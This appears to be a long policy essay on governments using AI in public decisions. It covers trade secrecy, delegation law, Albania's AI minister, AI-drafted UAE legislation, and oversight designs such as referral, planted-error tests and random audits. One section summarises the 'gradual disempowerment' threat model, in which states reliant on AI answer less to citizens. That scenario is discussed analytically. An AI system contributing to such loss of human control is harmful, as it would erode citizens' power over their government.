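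Trade secrecy can prevent an agency from examining what it bought. The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from the software company SAS to judge how much teachers improved their pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept the method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He did not think SAS had to give up its secrets, but he held that the district would have to change its policy if a secret formula made fair procedure impossible. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

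A supplier can also restrict what a government does with a product. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said limited the same two uses. Anthropic later sued over the government's actions.

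Both sides had a point about democratic control. Voters did not elect Anthropic, and a general can reasonably object to a company deciding which lawful operations its software may support. But Anthropic was free not to sell a product for uses it thought dangerous, and Congress could have settled the matter with a law. A limit in a contract protects the public only while the company insists on it and the government can't easily find another supplier.

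The government also depended on its supplier. The military had up to six months to replace Claude, which was still part of the Maven targeting system when the war against Iran began the day after Trump's order. A county welfare office that depends on one company's model would have far less bargaining power than the Pentagon.

### May a legislature delegate to an algorithm?

Under the US Constitution, Congress may let an agency make rules only if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that agencies could lawfully use learning algorithms under this doctrine. A learning algorithm needs a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, so people must state the goal more exactly than most statutes do. Courts also dislike private companies holding public power, because the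 companies may use it for their own benefit, but Coglianese and Lehr pointed out that an algorithm has no business interests. They compared it to a measuring instrument that officials use.

In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for a US government advisory body, Coglianese likewise finds no general legal bar to agencies using these systems. He thinks they suit repeated tasks with a clear objective and plenty of data. Combined with simulations, they might even help make policy by picking the best of several rules that people had written.

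The rent grants show a weakness in this argument. A person does set the objective, but that person may be an analyst or a supplier, and turning a vague statute into an exact objective means choosing between readings that the legislature left open. *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, also argues that legislatures gave agencies broad powers because expert officials could use judgment and adapt to new circumstances. An agency that passes this work to software it doesn't understand undermines the reason it was given those powers.

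Language models also fit the argument less well than the systems Coglianese and Lehr were writing about. An agency that uses a general-purpose model gives it instructions in ordinary prose, which can be as vague as the statute. The company that trained the model chose the mathematical objective without any particular benefit in mind. A legislature that wants control would therefore have to settle more of the policy itself, or require the agency to publish its instructions and show what results they produce.

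### The threat of algocracy

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher raises an objection to government organised around algorithms, which he calls "algocracy". The objection would apply even if every delegation were lawful. He assumes that a good result is not enough to make a public decision legitimate, and that the people subject to it should also be able to understand how the government reached it and take part. Algorithms may well produce better results than people, which gives governments a reason to rely on them. But if the algorithms are too complex for people to follow, relying on them reduces understanding and participation, so decisions could become less legitimate even as they become more accurate.

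Danaher considers two responses. Governments could keep such algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the better results the algorithms produce. Or they could use the algorithms while having people review them or using technology to improve people's understanding. He doubts that either response would work without sacrificing other things people value.

One reply is that government was never very easy to understand. Coglianese notes that it can be hard to work out how an institution reached a collective decision. Few citizens could explain how a ministry with thousands of staff arrived at a benefit rule. This weakens the comparison with the past, but citizens can at least summon a minister to a committee and ask how a decision was made.

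People could also participate by choosing the aims and leaving the methods to specialists. Voters don't need to follow the mathematics to debate whether rent grants should go to the worst-off families or to those the money would help most. I think this is the best answer to Danaher, though it requires someone to identify the political choices in a technical design and bring them to the public.

Many government systems, such as Robodebt's income averaging or Australia's aged-care algorithm, are also simple enough for outsiders to check once the government publishes them. Danaher's argument applies more strongly to large neural networks and language models, which remain hard to interpret even when the government publishes everything it has.

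### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI minister called Diella would take charge of public procurement. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on a government website. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% free of corruption", according to BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM*. A philosopher quoted by Channels TV raised much the same worry as Danaher, that a machine supposed to have the right answer would prevent any deliberation.

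The legal change was much smaller. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree did not list Diella among the ministers but made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions.

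By August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). In a speech published in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said the government was ready to start building a new procurement system. Diella would help with technical specifications, price ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but people would still make the decisions.

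Even a working system would not remove corruption from the choices people make before the bids arrive. If an official writes a specification for hospital scanners that only a friend's company can meet, a system that scores every bid correctly will pick that company. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, though the tenders in question do not include Diella's own development and nobody has yet been indicted.

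Ordinary reforms may matter more than the new system. By Rama's own figures, the share of procurement procedures that officials negotiated directly, without advance notice, fell from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year, before the system existed.

### Drafting laws in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies, so it has no elected government that could lose control. But it has gone unusually far in planning to use AI to make policy. In April 2025 its Cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, an AI system would regularly suggest changes to the law and make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster.

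A government white paper followed in January 2026. It proposes that AI draft legislation within limits set by people, with an authorised person in command at every critical point, according to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime*. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that the system was still in development that November. The Cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, hoped to offer it to officials and legislators the following year and said specialists would review its drafts.

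Whether the extra speed is harmless depends on where it comes from. If a law takes ten months and the system cuts that to three, the seven months saved might come from research and drafting, or from the time people have to object. Reviewers can also miss what a draft leaves out. If the system proposes three ways to regulate rents, none of them a cap, a reviewer may improve the wording of all three without considering a cap.

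In September 2026 the Cabinet also approved a system of 32 specialised AI assistants to advise it by analysing policies, assessing their effects and making recommendations, according to Aletihad's *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7* (2026). Ministers still make the decisions, at least formally.

A new UAE decree-law sets out who is responsible for decisions that involve AI. Al Bayan's *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026) reports that federal bodies may use AI systems in their decisions without amending each law separately. This does not count as delegating their powers, and a system may not exercise discretion in their place. The bodies must tell people when AI played a substantial part in preparing a decision that has legal effects for them, subject to secrecy and security.

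However, the decree-law does not cover systems that can't act by themselves and only write text, analyse information or make suggestions. A tool that only makes recommendations can still determine the outcome in practice, as happened in the Polish job centres. The required human review also varies with the risk and the system's independence, so how much control officials keep will depend largely on the Cabinet's detailed rules.

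### Will states that need people less still answer to them?

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues (2025) describe a slower way to lose control in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because states depend on them. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and people can force it to listen by refusing. If AI does most work, the government could collect its taxes from companies that run on AI, administer the country with few officials and defend it with few soldiers. Elections might continue, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring voters.

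An elected government can lose control without any AI system seizing power. Each time AI replaces people, it may do the work better and at lower cost, and a country that refuses to make the change may fall behind its rivals. These changes can also reinforce one another. As people lose economic power, they have fewer means to influence politics, while companies that profit from automation have more.

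Oil-rich states offer a rough comparison, because they can also fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens, but the evidence is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to cause dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive a government's financial independence from its citizens.

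Pensioners are another counterexample. Most no longer work or fight, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. Kulveit and his colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count because other people carry out the result. An election matters only if officials and soldiers obey the winner, and a government with few of either would depend less on their willingness to obey. So the number of people in government matters for more than the quality of its decisions, though nobody knows how many a democracy needs.

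### Using AI to scrutinise the government

AI could also make governments easier to control. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American government has long needed experts to deal with complicated problems, but that courts, Congress and the public then struggle to understand what the experts are doing. During the Supreme Court's discussions of a technical pollution case in the 1980s, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

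Courts have mostly responded by demanding more procedure, which has become a burden in itself. The government recently took three years to change one number, its limit on fine particles in the air. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. Caputo thinks AI could help overseers search such a record, translate technical passages and find the assumptions a conclusion depends on. A congressional committee with a small staff could then check an agency's reasoning as well as whether it followed the procedure.

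He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI:

- Each agency would keep a file on every system it uses in a decision, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions.
- An update that in effect amends the rule the system applies would require a new public process.
- Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its system properly, and no longer simply because it was expert.

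Caputo's proposed rule about updates would do the most to keep a system's aims under the elected government's control. Suppose a supplier releases a new version of a model that would lead an agency to refuse 12,000 of 100,000 claims instead of 10,000, although the statute has not changed and no official has chosen to be stricter. Under the rule, the agency might have to justify the change in public before adopting the new version.

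Overseers would need to be careful with their own AI tools. If an agency and a court use the same company's model, both may miss the same flaw. A confident summary can mislead a judge as easily as a caseworker. People may also understand a policy and still not stop it, as Robodebt showed.

An audit also measures how well a system meets the target it was given. Both of the city's rent-grant models could pass, and an AI tool could show the council that one favours the Adams family and the other the Clarks. The council would still have to choose between the models and defend its choice to the voters.

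## Which ways of dividing the decision between people and systems work?

After politicians set a system's goals, an agency still has to decide which cases to leave to the system and what officials should do with the rest. The simplest arrangement is to ask an official to approve every output, but the experiments suggest that officials then miss many errors. Agencies can divide the work in other ways and combine several of them.

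### Let the system approve but never refuse

Under *one-way automation*, a system may grant what people ask for, but only an official may refuse it. A request can then be wrongly refused only if an official makes a mistake.

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses this design for visitor visas. It began with online applications from China and India in 2018 and added all other countries in 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). Rules written by experienced officers first take out the complex cases, as the Bellissimo Law Group explained in a brief to Parliament. A model trained on past applications then sorts the rest into three tiers of complexity and approves the eligibility of some simple ones. For these, an officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada (a criminal record can prevent this) and makes the final decision, according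 to a government statement on openparliament.ca. An officer reviews every other application in full.

Officers might treat the lack of an automatic approval as a warning. IRCC trains them not to, and according to its impact assessment of two permit tools, the user manual states that the sorting gives no guidance on risk (IRCC, 2023). But the sorting does contain some information. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants are eligible and the tool approves 500 of the eligible ones. Only 300 of the remaining 500 are eligible, so the share falls from 80 to 60 percent. An officer who senses this may refuse borderline applicants more readily, though nothing in their files has changed. The department could counter this by mixing in some unlabelled files that the tool would have approved, which would also test the tool. IRCC already monitors whether officers reach the same approvals as the two permit tools.

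The design also doesn't protect people from waiting. If a tool clears half of all applications and the number of officers stays the same, each remaining application can get twice as much attention or a faster answer. If the department also halves the number of officers, the remaining applicants gain nothing. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the department's impact assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit. They found that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of delay and uncertainty, and that applicants tried to work out the criteria by comparing their cases with other people's. Reddit users aren't typical applicants, and their posts can't show whether the sorting caused a particular delay. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* points out that applicants can't tell either.

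Human officers can also refuse applications hastily. Das and colleagues describe Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that condenses visa files so officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers complained that the resulting refusals were generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence. The department replies that Chinook doesn't make or recommend decisions, but officers who decide for themselves can still issue such refusals.

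One-way automation protects people least when there isn't enough for everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes it for humanitarian aid, with a model that ranks households and "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone. Nobody has trained the model on real data yet. If 3,000 households are queued and there is money for 1,000, the household ranked 2,500th gets nothing, even though no one rejected it. Such rankings can also be badly wrong. Nowak cites an earlier programme in Togo that ranked rural households using mobile phone data and missed 53 percent of those it was meant to reach.

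The agency must also know which outcome is safer. For a benefit claim, it is usually payment. For an air strike, it is usually not striking, so a system could be allowed to block a target but never to approve one. In child protection, neither outcome is safe, because a needless investigation can harm a family and a child can die if the agency fails to investigate.

### Send the uncertain cases to officials

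Under *referral*, the system decides clear cases itself and passes uncertain ones to officials. German tax offices already do something similar. The European Union plans to do it on a much larger scale with ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors from 59 countries whose citizens don't need a visa. Frontex, the EU's border agency, expects the system to approve about 97 percent of applications automatically within minutes.

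ETIAS will compare each application with police, visa and border records. If it finds a match, staff in a central unit check whether the record belongs to the applicant. Under the regulation's chapter *Creation of the Application File*, the case goes to officials in the responsible country if the match is confirmed or the identity is still in doubt, and those officials issue or refuse the authorisation. ETIAS is therefore one-way as well.

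However, the software largely determines which travellers an official will check. According to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*, it will also use a watchlist and a profiling tool with "risk indicators" that Frontex's central unit defines. There are no results yet. ETIAS was due to start in late 2026, but its official website has dropped that date, according to The Connexion's *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*.

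To see when referring claims to people helps, suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims. The system gets 4 percent of the 8,000 clear claims wrong and 20 percent of the 2,000 hard ones.

| Who decides the hard claims | Errors in clear claims | Errors in hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 320 | 400 | 720 |
| Officials who err on 10 percent | 320 | 200 | 520 |
| The same officials, but copying the system in half of the cases | 320 | 300 | 620 |
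| Officials who err on 25 percent | 320 | 500 | 820 |

Good officials prevent 200 errors, but only 100 if they copy the system half the time. If they err on 25 percent of the hard claims, the agency would do better to let the system decide every claim. This can easily happen because claims that are hard for the system may also be hard for people. An agency should therefore refer to officials the cases they decide better than the system does, which it can identify only by testing both.

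Referring more cases to officials isn't always safer. If officials err on 5 percent of clear claims and the system errs on 4 percent, referring 1,000 clear claims to officials will add ten errors.

Even with the good officials, 320 of the 520 remaining errors are in claims that nobody reviews. A system can be wrong without indicating any uncertainty, as the language models tested on incomplete Colorado unemployment claims often were. Referral therefore needs a separate check on the cases the system decides alone.

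Concentrating on fewer cases may also suit the officials. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as making sure borderline cases got a fair grade. The workshops only recorded how people experienced the work, so they don't show that checking borderline cases catches more errors.

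### Ask the official first

An official can also record a decision before seeing the system's result. The official may then change it, but the record keeps both versions.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which wrong recommendations swayed people less if they had already made their own judgment. Canada's immigration department uses a related method with its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which looks for patterns in confirmed fraud cases. The department uses these patterns to pick applications for extra verification, but it doesn't share the tool's outputs directly with the officers who decide those applications, so that they won't refuse someone just because a system flagged the file.

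When an official and a system judge each case separately, their disagreements also show where to look for errors. Suppose each is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases with two possible outcomes, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 180 cases and make the same mistake in ten. If a second official settles the disagreements and is right 90 percent of the time, 18 of those will still be wrong, for a total of 28 errors instead of 100. But people and systems often struggle with the same cases. If they share 50 of their 100 errors, the same procedure leaves 60 errors.

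Asking officials for their own judgment before showing them the system's answer saves little time, and officials who know the answer is coming may judge carelessly at first. They may also defend their first judgment against good advice. Agencies that can't ask officials first in every case could do so in a random sample, which would at least show how well their officials decide without the system.

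### Plant errors to test the reviewers

Airports routinely test X-ray screeners with software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into the images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefits office could test its staff the same way by adding wrong recommendations to the files they review, as long as it removes the errors before any letter goes out.

An agency can use the results to estimate how many real errors its reviewers miss. Suppose an office plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 30, or 60 percent. If they also find 90 real errors in the same month, the real total is probably about 150, so they missed about 60. Fifty planted errors give only a rough catch rate, so the reviewers may have missed anywhere from about 30 to 105 real errors.

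Planted errors may also keep people alert. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search simulated luggage for particular objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. Officials who check a good system's decisions also see few mistakes, and planted errors give them more to find.

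The test can mislead if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. For example, a wrong date of birth is easier to invent and to catch than a subtle misreading of someone's disability. Staff may also resent the test if managers use it to punish individuals rather than to fix workloads and software.

### Audit a random sample

In a random audit, investigators redo a random sample of finished cases from the beginning, including those that no official has seen. American states do this every week with paid and refused unemployment claims. Like Germany's random checks of tax returns, these audits can reveal errors that were never flagged.

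An audit of 400 of the 8,000 clear claims in the referral example would find about 16 errors. The agency could conclude that the system is wrong in roughly 2 to 6 percent of clear claims, which is precise enough for the agency to notice if the error rate doubles after a software update. But the sample would miss a fault that affects only one claim in 1,000 about two-thirds of the time. If an agency suspects that its system fails people with rare diseases, it should draw an extra sample from that group.

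An audit corrects only the sampled cases unless the agency then reopens similar ones, as Michigan eventually did with its fraud findings. Auditors also have to check the facts behind each decision, since reviewing only Robodebt's arithmetic would not have revealed its errors.

### Appeal to someone who can change the result

An appeal lets people who believe a decision was wrong have it reviewed. For this to work, the agency has to tell them what it decided and why, and a person who didn't make the original decision has to consider new evidence. That person also needs the power to change the result, which Australia's aged-care assessors lost. It helps if payments continue during the appeal. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their benefits.

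Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban explain why appeals often fail in practice. Claimants rarely have a lawyer, can't understand the system and struggle with the formal procedure. Hearing officers often defer to the system, or have no other standard to apply because its score has replaced the older criteria. If a score is the only accepted measure of how much home care someone needs, an officer who thinks 20 hours a week is too little has no basis for awarding 30.

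Even a good appeals process catches few errors if most people don't use it. Suppose 300 of the 520 errors left after referral are wrong refusals. If one in five of the people wrongly refused appeals and three-quarters of them win, appeals correct 45 errors. The wrong approvals remain, since nobody appeals against a payment. Appeals work best for errors about circumstances that only the claimant knows about, and they can't replace audits.

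### Green's institutional oversight

Some reformers focus more on who has to show that a design works than on the design itself. Green argues that the usual rules let an agency use almost any algorithm as long as a person is involved. He would replace those rules with two stages of institutional oversight, both required before the agency may use the system.

In the first stage, the agency justifies its plan in writing. It has to show that the proposed use shouldn't be banned outright, as many campaigners say police use of facial recognition should be. It then considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, which depends on rigorous tests, openness about how it works and how much harm an error would do.

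| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | People, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People only |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also has to test them together. Green suggests starting with cheap online experiments on members of the public, followed by laboratory tests with the officials who would use the system. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking how officials use it, since habits change. None of the existing policies he surveyed required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

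In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can reject the plan. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they do with new regulations.

This proposal's main strength is that it makes the agency's leaders answer for the design, so they can't easily blame a caseworker later. But it puts the burden of proof on the algorithm and lets people decide by default, even where nobody has measured how well they do. The Los Angeles court that overlooked serious defects in debt cases would keep deciding them without being tested. Public approval also protects some people better than others. Visa applicants, for example, live abroad and can't vote for the government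 that sorts their applications.

Many AI systems are already in use, so reviews that cover only new purchases would miss most of the systems now affecting people. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that by 2024, 59 percent of state and local government employees said their agency had made an AI application available. It argues that too many state leaders ask how to use AI before deciding whether to use it at all.

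### Naming the person's job

The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers add a person to make up for whatever machines do badly, and forget that the combination creates problems of its own. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers also rarely say what the person is there to do. The professors list nine jobs the person could do.

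| Job | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that don't suit the case |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Protect the dignity of the person affected |
| Accountability | Take the legal responsibility or the blame |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something, or represent human values |
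| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

People who oversee automated decisions need different powers for different jobs. Correcting errors requires the power to change the result, while explaining decisions only requires understanding them. A person whose job is to slow decisions down may be useful even without improving accuracy, just as slow manual investigations would have limited the damage from Robodebt. If an agency states what the person's job is, it can check whether they are doing it, and critics can object if the real purpose is to have someone to blame.

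Crootof and colleagues want regulators to look at the whole arrangement, including the software, the training, the workload and the employer's incentives. Their best example is American railway regulation. Designers of automatic train controls must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time and use no more than seven colours on the display. Companies must also write down their assumptions about how people will behave, so they can later compare these assumptions with what happened.

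Many American states require doctors to consult a prescription-monitoring algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind one widely used algorithm says its score doesn't replace the doctor's judgment. But a doctor who ignores a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. That risk leaves doctors little freedom to overrule the score, and better training or a clearer screen wouldn't change that.

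The railway comparison is limited because everyone agrees that trains shouldn't crash, and crashes are easy to count. A benefits agency has to balance wrong refusals, wrong payments and fair treatment, and many of its errors are never discovered. Crootof and colleagues acknowledge that their examples come from fields where failures can kill, and that such detailed regulation may cost too much elsewhere.

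### Rethinking the Loop

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban apply similar ideas to public benefits in a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, two American advocacy groups. They want claimants to help oversee a system from the first plans until the agency retires it. A claimant will notice at once if a database has attached somebody else's record to their name, but a caseworker may have no reason to suspect the error. They also propose paying claimants for this work and giving them a formal right to information from agencies and contractors.

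Arrangements that work also separate individual errors from faults in the system. If an algorithm regularly gives people with cerebral palsy too little home care, senior staff should change the algorithm so that caseworkers don't have to correct it one person at a time. If the override rate suddenly drops, managers should find out why, since the system may have improved or staff may have stopped checking.

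Most of these recommendations are sensible, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban admit that research doesn't yet show which kinds of oversight work best for benefits. Their list is also long, and an agency short of staff could adopt the easiest parts, such as a training module on bias, and leave out the time and authority that officials need.

### Cost and delay

Agencies buy these systems to save time, and checking uses up some of it. How much depends on the design. If an official spent half an hour on each of the 10,000 claims in the referral example, the work would take 5,000 hours. Reviewing only the 2,000 hard claims would take 1,000 hours, and auditing 400 clear ones for an hour each would take another 400, so the agency would still save 72 percent of the time. If it spread the same 1,400 hours over every claim, each would get about eight minutes.

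Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to count the cost of oversight before adopting a system, because that cost will probably offset some of the expected savings. If a system saves money only when nobody checks it, the savings may not be real, as Australia found with Robodebt.

Delay is a more serious objection, since claimants suffer from it directly. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that when an agency can't review cases in time, it consider presuming the claims valid. That rule would be reckless for gun licences, but suppose 1,000 benefit claims for $500 a month are delayed and 800 of them are valid. Paying them all for one month would spare 800 households from going without money. It would also send $100,000 to people who don't qualify, though the agency could recover some of it.

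Testing a system before adoption delays its benefits too. An agency can shorten the wait by running the system on old cases, or alongside officials who don't see its results. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human reviewer sometimes still won't be worth the cost, and point to accuracy standards, audits and a right to contest decisions as possible substitutes.
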